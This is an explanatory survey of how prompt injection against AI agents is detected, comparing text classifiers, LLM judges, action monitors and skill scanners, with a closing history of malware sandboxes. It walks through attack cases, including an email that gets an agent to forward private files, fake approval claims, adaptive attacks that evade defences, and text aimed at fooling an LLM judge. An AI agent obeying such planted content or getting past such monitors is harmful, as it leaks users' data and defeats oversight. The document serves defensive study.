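# Judging untrusted content by what it makes an AI agent do

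## What is being judged, and the two ways to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, running a command or sending a message. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for, such as incoming email, web pages, shared files and add-on packages. Some of this content is prompt injection, which an attacker writes to get the agent to do something its user did not ask for. Security teams can look for prompt injection either by inspecting the content or by running an agent or a model on it and watching the result.

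### How an agent comes to act on a stranger's text

An agent works in a loop. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request go into one text called the context. The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a tool call. For a tool call, ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the context again.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's context at step t as Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁), where T is the user's task, the As are the agent's earlier actions and the Os are what the tools returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of Hₜ. A stranger's email enters as one of the Os and stays in the context with the user's task, so it can influence every later action.

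Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that trusted instructions and outside data reach a model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, which all pass through the same layers of the network. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to give them less weight, but neither measure guarantees that the model will keep data separate from instructions.

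In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model offers nothing equivalent, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Such attacks have already worked on commercial products. In the EchoLeak case, cited in lecture slides from UT Austin, a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

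### Skills, which are both text and code

A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions, scripts and files that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent uses one. At start-up, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads that skill's main instruction file into its context, then opens other files or runs bundled scripts as the task requires. The payload, the part of the content that produces the harmful action, can therefore be in the instructions, the code, or another file that the agent opens only for certain tasks.

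Skills are an awkward kind of untrusted content because the user wants the agent to follow them, so a reviewer learns nothing from the presence of instructions. Powerful capabilities aren't strong evidence of malice either. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half of them could run shell commands, which give broad control over a computer. Seven in ten had at least one capability this consequential, but only about one in twenty were suspected of being malicious. There are also too many skills to read by hand. Crawls that Pandey and colleagues cite found 15,082 skills on one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

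### One message in three settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email. One message, which looks like a note from the office manager, describes a records procedure in which assistants forward the contracts folder to an archive address before the end of the month. The address belongs to a stranger. If the agent follows the procedure, it sends private files outside the company, and the user sees an ordinary summary.

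OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real message of this type, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It was written as a routine follow-up about staff paperwork, and it worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT for research on that day's emails.

The same sentence about the contracts folder could appear in a security manual as an example of what staff should look out for. If the agent is asked to summarise the manual, the sentence is harmless, and a company would want its agent to read it. Detectors that go by wording often wrongly flag documents like this. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks. A text classifier, a small trained model that scores how much a text resembles an injection, wrongly flagged 51.9% of them when it relied on word patterns alone.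 Prompt Guard 2, a small language model that Meta trained to detect injections, wrongly flagged 21.3%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a simple classifier gave a 0.85 probability of injection to a request for help writing a prompt that would resist hijacking.

In a third setting, the procedure is genuine, the office manager did send the note, and the user has asked the agent to work through the office's requests, so forwarding the folder is part of its task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds its definitions around cases like this. Identically worded requests to delete a file can be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who issued them and what the user authorised.

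A message can be harmful without containing a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which it can't determine from the wording. To measure the problem, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause, which was either a claim of authority or a neutral remark. Two versions of Prompt Guard, given only the emails, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the variants apart. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

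Meta trained these classifiers to find injection wording, which the emails did not contain, but attackers can also avoid that wording. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies content that passes for trusted facts, such as the name of a comment's author, so that the agent continues the user's own task using false information. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less.

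### What the content contains, and what an agent does with it

We can judge untrusted content by what it contains or by what an agent does after reading it. Static analysis examines what the content contains without running anything on it. Dynamic analysis runs an agent, model or program on the content and observes the result.

Both terms come from work on malicious software. MITRE's *Dynamic Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, defines the method as executing or opening a file in a synthetic environment (a sandbox) to determine whether it is malicious. Practitioners also call this detonation. Unlike a program, an email has effects only through the model that reads it, so the choice of model, the user's request and the available tools are all part of the test.

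Asking a language model whether a text is malicious is a popular way to inspect it, and it counts as static analysis. The LLM judge processes the content, which can make this look like dynamic analysis, but its output is a judgment about the text. If the same judge is given the record of an agent's run, its judgment is about behaviour and counts as part of a dynamic analysis.

He et al. argue for judging untrusted content mainly by the agent's behaviour, because an agent fails when it acts on that content, and suspicious text that leads to no action does no damage. As evidence, they cite an injection that was framed as office policy and contained no override phrase. It got past PromptArmor, a defence that screens text. Their argument is persuasive for the contracts folder, where the damage comes from a tool call. It is less persuasive when the damage is in the agent's answer, as when an injected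 passage biases a paper review, and He et al. exclude that case from their defence.

Observing the agent doesn't remove the need for context either. The agent makes the same call, with the same folder attached, in both the trap and the genuine procedure. To tell them apart, an observer also has to know what the user asked for and whose address it is.

### Attempt, success and harm

A test run can support three different findings. An attempt means that someone wrote the content to steer a model. Success means that a particular agent carried out the attacker's task while working on a particular assignment. Harm means that damage followed, and in the example the damage is that a stranger has the contracts.

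Most individual prompt injection attempts fail. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 460,000 attacks submitted to LLMail-Inject, a public contest against a defended email assistant. Defences caught 49.66% of submissions after the assistant had retrieved the message. Another 46.80% got past the defences but produced no tool call. Only 0.72% fully succeeded, with the right tool, recipient and content. That is still about 3,300 successes, so a low success rate per message is little reassurance when attackers can keep sending messages.

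A detector can be good at finding attempted attacks but poor at finding the ones that work. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injections on each of two open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful only if the response materially followed the attacker's instruction, so quoting, translating or refusing it did not count. They then compared five detectors that read signals inside the model. On the Qwen model, PIShield, which its developers designed to detect the presence of an injection, separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.898, but its AUROC for successful attacks was only 0.637. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, had an AUROC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones.

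An attack can also succeed without causing harm. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) imagines a user who lets her agent send her calendar to anyone requesting a meeting. If an attacker's email instructs the agent to send the calendar and the agent complies, the attacker learns only what an honest meeting request would have revealed. If the email also gets the agent to include a password reset code, the attacker gains something that no honest request could have produced. Dongol's criterion covers only leaks, so other harms, such as a deleted folder, would need a different test.

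In a sandbox, the contracts are usually decoys and the outgoing message reaches nobody, so the tester sees the attack succeed but has to infer the harm it would do in real use. Inferring that content is safe because the agent did nothing harmful in one run is weaker still. A malicious message that works half the time, like the one in OpenAI's account, has a 50% chance of failing in a single trial and about a 3% chance of failing in all of five independent trials.

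### Before, during and after

The information available to a check depends on when it runs. A mail gateway can examine a message, or a marketplace can test a skill, before the content reaches the live agent. Catching harmful content at this point prevents all of its effects on the agent. But the tester has to guess which request, model and tools will be involved when an agent reads the content.

Judging at the moment of action takes less guesswork, because the user's real request and the agent's exact proposed call are both known. In the system from He and colleagues, the check runs at this point, before each tool call executes. OpenAI runs a narrower check in ChatGPT. Its software looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

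Reviewers can use logs to judge what the agent did afterwards. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed calls can expose their early attempts. In the email example, a log review would come too late to protect the contracts folder, but it might still protect a colleague who received the same note.

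### Measuring errors

Suppose a gateway checks 1,000 messages, 20 of them malicious. Testers also give each malicious message once to an unprotected agent and record whether it carries out the attacker's task. The counts below are invented.

| Messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious, agent carries out the attacker's task | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Malicious, agent does not | 14 | 1 | 15 |
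| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low even though the detector flags only 5% of harmless items, because harmless items far outnumber malicious ones.

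The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Without the gateway, it is 5 of 20, or 25%. If the gateway deletes whatever it flags, three attacks still succeed and the rate falls to 15%. A detector with 80% recall has stopped only two of the five attacks that would have succeeded, because most of the attacks it caught would have failed anyway. These numbers are made up, but PIShield's results tend in the same direction on both models that Gupta and Tembey tested.

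Plain accuracy is of little use when the event of interest is rare. In the LLMail-Inject data, a program that predicted failure for every submission would be right 99.28% of the time.

Attack success rates measured in one setting are also a poor guide to rates in another. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 82% to 100% on simulated banking tasks, but for nine small open-weight models that are now old. The attacker's effort can matter as much as the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a fixed set of attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time. The rate against the same assistant rose to 96.7% when they used an automated procedure that kept revising the false context around the request.

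## Judging the text: classifiers and language-model judges

The simplest defence checks each piece of untrusted content before it reaches the agent and removes anything that looks like an injection. Text classifiers and LLM judges can both do this without any change to the agent.

### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A classifier starts as a small general-purpose language model. Developers collect texts labelled as attacks or as harmless, run them through the model and adjust its weights until attacks get higher scores than harmless texts. The model may learn any difference between the two groups. If most attacks come from forums and most harmless texts from news sites, it can do well in training by recognising forum text.

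Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, removed this shortcut by building pairs of web pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. They made 38,675 pairs, most of them around injections found on live websites, and used 29,500 pairs to train a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. If f(x) is the model's raw score for page x, x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean twin, training minimises

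L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes the model more as its predicted probability moves away from the correct label, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless page. The last term adds a penalty when the attacked page's score doesn't exceed its twin's by a margin m. Softplus is a smooth version of "this number if it is positive, otherwise zero", and λ sets the term's weight. Since the pages differ only in the injection, the model can widen the gap between their scores only by responding to the injection.

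Software converts the classifier's raw score to a number between 0 and 1 and flags any content that scores above a threshold. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested open-source detectors on 11,000 prompts designed to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts. For one classifier, raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 reduced the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 5.0% to 1.4%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 98.6% to 96.8%.

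A 5% false-positive rate is a serious problem for an agent that reads many tool results per task. If an agent reads 20 harmless results and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% at that rate, compared with 18% at a 1% rate.

### Benchmark scores that don't carry over

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) therefore compared fifteen classifiers, each at the threshold that gave it a 1% false-positive rate. Liu used two agent benchmarks: AgentDojo, which simulates office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model, which produced results certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and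 coding answers with planted instructions.

| Classifier | AgentDojo recall | τ-bench recall | BIPIA recall | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at default threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

A team choosing by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which is close to useless on AgentDojo at this threshold. PIGuard's published training data explains much of this, because it includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so having seen the attack text didn't help. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs in the same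 form as its training data. Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its data and any of the benchmarks. Only these two detectors came with enough published data to audit, so the explanation is less certain for the others.

PIGuard falsely flagged a banking tool's confirmation that a password had been updated, scoring it 1.00 for injection. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacker present.

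### Asking a language model

The prompt for an LLM judge usually contains a description of prompt injection, some examples, the suspect text and a required answer format. Rebuff, one of the tools that Gakh and Bahsi tested, has its judge return a number from 0 to 1. Their results are for two models that are now old. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Rebuff caught 91.4% of attacks but also flagged 49.9% of harmless prompts. With GPT-4o, it caught 86.8% of attacks and flagged 2.1% of harmless prompts.

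Rebuff gives its judge only the suspect text, while Liu also gave two small judges the user's request and asked them whether the tool result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, the judges detected between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, but only 8% and 15% on BIPIA. AgentDojo's attacks are all meant to cause an action, while BIPIA also has attacks that set the agent an unrelated task or change the form of its answer. Liu's question covered some of these goals better than others.

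AgentWatcher, which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, gives its judge still more context, along with a list of written rules. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher measures how much attention a language model pays to each part of the outside content while processing that action. It keeps three excerpts of about 210 tokens each from around the peaks.
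2. A second model, the monitor, receives the user's task, the excerpts, the proposed action and the rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as text that asks for work beyond the task or poses as a system message. Others exempt instructions that the task requires and content from a source the user named.
3. The monitor writes a brief explanation and then answers either "no" or "yes", quoting the injected text if it answers yes.

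AgentWatcher uses one piece of behavioural evidence, the proposed action, but it still judges whether the text contains an injection. In the contracts example, the monitor would have the user's request for a summary and the agent's proposal to forward a folder, which should be enough to flag the note. If the user had asked the agent to work through the office manager's requests, the exemption for named sources would let the genuine note through. It would probably let a forged note through too, if the monitor attributed it to the office manager.

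On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 71%. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor all of the outside content instead of excerpts, attack success was just as low and the agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks, so the excerpts don't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Excerpts helped on a set of long coding documents, where direct attacks succeeded 3% of the time with them and 10% without.

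Long documents are hard for detectors other than AgentWatcher. When the task was to summarise government reports, direct attacks succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 86% with PromptGuard, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher.

### Frontier models as judges

These experiments used small or older models as judges. Chen and colleagues also tested recent frontier models on their web pages and ranked the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On pages in HTML form, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models (91.6%), but it wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.0%, but its overall accuracy implies that it missed about a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it answered, or 23.6% if refusals count as flags.

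The small classifier trained on the paired pages did better than all of them, with an F1 of 98.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, and Liu's results suggest that this helps a great deal. The collection may also make the language models look better than they are. Chen and colleagues had three language models cast a total of six votes on whether each page contained an injection, and kept only pages with at least four yes votes. The test therefore mostly lacks injections that such models tend to miss.

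### Effects on a working agent

He et al. used AgentDojo to measure how an agent performs with a defence in place, which a detector's scores don't show. They compared their own defence, which re-runs the agent's step, with several others. Three of the others work by reading text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers, while PromptArmor prompts an off-the-shelf language model to find and remove injected instructions. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which is a current frontier model. Attack success below is the average over four fixed attack templates, and "tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

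| Defence | Gemini: tasks completed | Gemini: attack success | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 59.8% | 15.5% |
| PromptGuard | 40.2% | 9.6% | 45.7% | 11.2% |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 37.0% | 0.6% |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 56.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor looks best here because it stopped nearly all the attacks and reduced the task completion rate by only about three percentage points. PIGuard stopped about as many attacks but reduced task completion by more than 20 points. PromptGuard's average combines very different results for different attacks. On Gemini, attacks that openly told the agent to disregard its instructions succeeded 1.4% of the time, while messages posing as a note from the user succeeded 19.8%of the time.

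Studies disagree about how much PIGuard reduces task completion. Wang and colleagues also ran it on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and found that completed tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. Liu's count of interrupted tasks fits the larger loss better. The two teams may have configured the detector or handled flagged content differently.

The fixed attacks also make PIGuard and PromptArmor look stronger than they are. He et al. gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker knew how the defence worked, saw its decisions and revised the injection after each failure. On Gemini, attack success rose from 4.9% to 52.5% against PIGuard and from 0% to 29.5% against PromptArmor. On Llama, it rose from 0% to 55.7% against PIGuard and from 0% to 41.0% against PromptArmor. The test didn't include PromptGuard.

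Successful attacks on PIGuard with Gemini typically took about five attempts. With only 61 cases, these rates could easily be off by ten percentage points, and few real attackers would have so much information. Still, a defence that lets through 30% to 55% of attacks from a persistent opponent isn't enough to protect a valuable target. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on small open models, even fixed attacks got past most of the six simple defences, which included keyword filtering and an LLM judge.

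### Scanning skills

A skill scanner inspects a package before anyone installs it. Rule-based scanners compare the files with a list of suspicious patterns, such as code that downloads and runs a program or opens a password file. VirusTotal, a Google service, checks files with many antivirus engines. Some newer scanners add a language model that reads the instructions and scripts together and assesses whether they fit the skill's stated purpose.

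Rules are fast and easy to audit, but they match only what their writers anticipated. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, one set of text patterns caught 24.8% of attack prompts and missed some simple ones because they used a synonym that wasn't on the list.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 of the most downloaded skills from a public marketplace, which it treated as harmless.

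| Scanner | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sentry, full | Rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with LLM | Rules and GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 (13.7%) |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

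Snyk and VirusTotal rarely flag harmless skills because they respond only to explicit evidence, such as a known malicious program. They also miss most malicious skills, because the harmful step is often a plausible prerequisite or a sentence of ordinary instructions, which matches no signature. Cisco's rules caught 46.9% of attacks carried in code but only 18.7% of those carried in instructions. The scanners with language models catch far more because they can infer what a skill is meant to do, but they also flag many harmless skills that have good reasons to install helper programs, run shell commands or request access tokens.

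VirusTotal's measured recall depends on which malicious skills are in the test. It caught 87.9% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from a public marketplace, including 99.3% of the 609 that delivered malware but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703. Guo and colleagues generated most of the benchmark's other malicious skills with a language model to cover a wide range of attacks, including ones that are still rare. The full benchmark is therefore a better test of breadth, while the marketplace set is closer to what users have faced so far.

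The benchmark may also favour scanners that use a language model. A generated skill with malicious instructions could qualify if the test agent either followed them or recognised and refused them, so some of the attacks are ones a language model had already spotted.

Newer tests of Cisco's scanner give very different results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests on skills from unfamiliar sources, found that the local scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used a smaller set, tuned the number of alerts needed for a malicious verdict, and found that the default scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (68) and flagged more harmless ones (40). The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but no scanner in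 either test combined high recall with few false alarms. Disguise makes detection even harder. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that scanners caught almost none of the less obvious malicious skills.

Scanners also disagree with one another. Koc (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and all three flagged only 0.69% of the full collection. The comparison doesn't show which scanner was right, but a clean result from one is weak evidence that the others would also find nothing.

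### Why reading fails

Many of these errors occur because, as in the contracts example, the same words are harmless in one task and harmful in another. Giving a detector the user's request doesn't necessarily solve this. Liu tried it with Sheltron, a classifier that can accept the user's goal as an extra input, though its documentation doesn't describe this use. The share of harmless AgentDojo results it flagged rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. AgentWatcher's monitor can reason about the task, but Wang and colleagues still found some harmless instructions hard to tell from malicious ones.

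Other failures come from reading only part of a package. Malicious-package scanners look for dangerous code, and prompt injection detectors look for manipulative language, but a skill can split an attack between its code and its instructions. The instructions might have the agent download a file that a bundled script later runs, and neither part looks malicious alone. Guo and colleagues tested existing tools of both types on whole skills. GuardDog, a package scanner, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Prompt Guard 2, a prompt injection detector, caught 26.2% and also flagged 1,255 harmless skills.

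Combining the verdicts didn't help much. One pair of tools caught 99.2% of malicious skills when either tool could raise the alarm, but it also flagged 96.4% of harmless ones. Requiring both tools in a pair to agree reduced false alarms but usually made recall fall sharply. Neither tool examines how the code and instructions fit together, which is what reveals the attack.

Even a perfect detector of instructions would miss attacks that contain none and rely on false information instead.

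Another weakness of LLM judges is that the text they examine can influence their answers. Gakh and Bahsi found that some attack prompts caused Rebuff's GPT-3.5 judge to output something other than a score. When they added text aimed at the judge, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rated an attack as harmless, and the attack still worked on the main application. They blame the way Rebuff inserts untrusted text into the judge's prompt, and argue that switching to a stronger model wouldn't fix the problem. A classifier that outputs only a score can't be made to give a different kind of answer, but attackers can still search for wording that scores low, as they did with PIGuard.

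Chen and colleagues found that some models flagged an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. This is a reason to run the judge as a separate step, even when the judge and the agent use the same model.

### Where reading has the advantage

Reading the content is usually the fastest way to check it. In He and colleagues' timings on Gemini, an AgentDojo run took 11.5 seconds on average with no defence, 10.1 seconds with PromptGuard and 6.7 seconds with PIGuard. The classifiers appear to save time by removing text that the agent would otherwise process. LLM judges are slower. PromptArmor raised the average to 21.1 seconds, and a single AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on one A100 GPU. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as shell commands or access to credentials.

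A scanner can also read text that a test run would never reach. An agent testing a skill opens only the files its assigned task calls for, while a scanner can read every file, including one meant for a task that few users request. Instructions that take effect only under certain conditions are also visible to a scanner, but it may fail to flag many of them. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of such instructions at a 1% false-positive rate.

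## What malware and web-page sandboxes showed

In the 2000s, antivirus companies had to decide whether to judge programs, and later web pages, by reading their code or by running it. Attackers had learned to fool scanners, so the companies turned to sandboxes, which attackers then learned to fool as well.

### Why matching bytes stopped working

A traditional virus scanner keeps a database of signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, and flags any file that contains one. Analysts wrote most signatures by hand after studying a new sample. Bayer, Moser and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Dynamic analysis of malicious code* that an antivirus company received up to several hundred new samples a day. Egele, Scholte and colleagues (2012) wrote in *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* that thousands a day were not unusual, and that many were variants of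 malware the companies already knew.

Researchers tried to make malware signatures harder to evade by describing what code does instead of its exact bytes. One detector searched for any sequence of operations that would copy a program's own file to another location, as worms do. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* how well such detectors would hold up against malware writers who knew about them. They built a tool that rewrites a finished program so that it behaves the same but is much harder to analyse. It replaces fixed values, such as the location of the next piece of code, with calculations that always produce those values but are hard to work out without running them.

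They tried the tool on three well-known worms. Four commercial scanners and the behaviour-describing detector all recognised the original versions. After the tool rewrote the worms, two of the scanners missed all three and the other two missed one each. The scanners that still caught some were matching bytes in the worms' stored data, which a worm's author can also change. The behaviour-describing detector, though more advanced, missed all three.

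The disguise was practical for attackers. With the simpler calculations, programs grew by 237% on average, and programs that compute heavily ran about 50% slower, which matters little to attackers using other people's computers. Scanners could flag the disguise itself, but Moser and colleagues point out that legitimate companies also obfuscate their code to protect it from competitors.

### What no detector can do

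Better analysis tools can undo some disguises, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. To see why, suppose that someone had a perfect detector. A programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then does harm if the result is "harmless" and does nothing if the result is "harmful". Either result would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

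This rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people write. Static analysis works well on ordinary software because hard cases seldom come up there, but malware authors can add them on purpose.

Moser and colleagues gave an example that doesn't depend on a paradox. They hid values behind a logic puzzle called 3-satisfiability, or 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle has a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true:

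(V₁₁ ∨ V₁₂ ∨ V₁₃) ∧ (V₂₁ ∨ V₂₂ ∨ V₂₃) ∧ … ∧ (Vₙ₁ ∨ Vₙ₂ ∨ Vₙ₃)

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a whole list of such conditions. It is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. A static analyser would have to solve the instance to be certain of the hidden value. The running program only has to test one assignment, and it got the value after checking fewer than seven conditions on average.

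Running a program therefore exposes harmful behavior despite many disguises, but whether a program will ever do harm is still undecidable in general. A program that does no harm during one run might still do harm in a longer run, on another date or on another machine, so only a harmful run settles the question.

### Inside an early program sandbox

TTAnalyze, which Bayer and colleagues built for Windows programs, shows what an early sandbox did. It used an emulator, a program that simulates a complete computer in software, including the processor and hard disk. A run went as follows:

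1. TTAnalyze loaded a saved copy of a Windows XP machine that had just started up, then created the suspect program on it without letting it run yet.
2. A small probe inside Windows looked up a memory address unique to the suspect program and sent it to TTAnalyze, which ran outside the simulated machine. TTAnalyze could then distinguish the suspect program's instructions from everything else the processor was doing.
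3. The program started. The emulator processed its code in short blocks, and before each block TTAnalyze checked whether the program was about to call a Windows function on a watch list. A program needs such functions to open a file, send data or start another program.
4. When the program called one of these functions, TTAnalyze recorded the details, such as the name of the file. If they were ambiguous, it could insert a call of its own, for example to check whether the program was creating a new file or opening an old one.
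5. At the end, TTAnalyze reported changes to files and to the registry (the Windows settings database), activity involving services and other processes, and all network traffic.

Other tools monitored programs by hooking, which means rewriting the start of each system function so that calls pass through the monitor first. Malware can detect the rewritten code. TTAnalyze ran programs in an emulator and changed nothing they could inspect, but emulation is slow, and a program can detect the slowdown by timing itself.

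Bayer and colleagues compared TTAnalyze's reports on ten common malware samples with descriptions published by the antivirus company Kaspersky. Four reports matched completely. Three differed because the samples behaved differently from Kaspersky's descriptions, which a manual check confirmed. In the other three, TTAnalyze missed changes to the registry because the malware had a Windows system process make them, and TTAnalyze recorded only the malware's own process.

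One of these three samples, the Sober.Y email worm, also showed that harm can take more than one run to appear. In the first run, it copied itself into a new folder and started one of the copies. TTAnalyze recorded the worm reading through files all over the disk only when the researchers ran that copy separately. According to Kaspersky, the worm collected email addresses from its victims' machines.

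### Browsers sent out as bait

A browser opening a web page is a closer parallel to an agent reading untrusted content. In the mid-2000s, many pages carried exploits, which use a flaw in the browser to install malware on a visitor's computer without permission. Microsoft's HoneyMonkey system, described in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006), looked for these pages by visiting them.

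A "monkey program" opened a browser in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), visited a page, and waited two minutes without clicking on anything. If a new program file or registry entry appeared outside the browser's own folders, the system classified the page as an exploit, because nobody had agreed to install anything. This rule didn't require a description of the attack, so it worked equally well on unreported flaws.

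Each virtual machine opened up to ten pages at once. If anything suspicious happened, the system revisited those pages one at a time. This saves work when attacks are rare. At the rate HoneyMonkey found among popular pages, about 0.7% of batches of ten would contain an attack, so checking 1,000 pages would take roughly 107 sessions. In practice, a machine eventually checked 8,000 pages a day in batches, compared with 500 to 700 individually.

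Wang, Beck and colleagues scanned a list of suspicious pages and the million pages people clicked most often in a search engine. They then followed redirects from the attacking pages to find other pages involved in the attacks.

| | Suspicious pages | Popular pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pages scanned | 16,190 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacking pages found | 207 (1.28%) | 710 (0.071%) |
| Total after following redirects | 752 | 1,036 |
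| Sites hosting them | 288 | 470 |

Whether a page could infect a visitor's machine depended on the machine's software. Of the 752 pages from the suspicious list, 688 could infect an early version of Windows XP with no security updates. Only 204 could infect a later version without updates, and 17 could infect that later version with updates up to early 2005. None could infect a fully updated machine, so a tester who used only up-to-date machines would have judged every page safe.

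In early July 2005, HoneyMonkey detected one of the pages infecting a fully updated machine through a flaw that Microsoft knew about but hadn't yet fixed. This was the first confirmed report to Microsoft of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. Within five days, 26 of the 752 pages, all harmless to a fully updated machine in June, had adopted the new exploit, and 25 of them were sending visitors to a single site that the researchers hadn't seen before.

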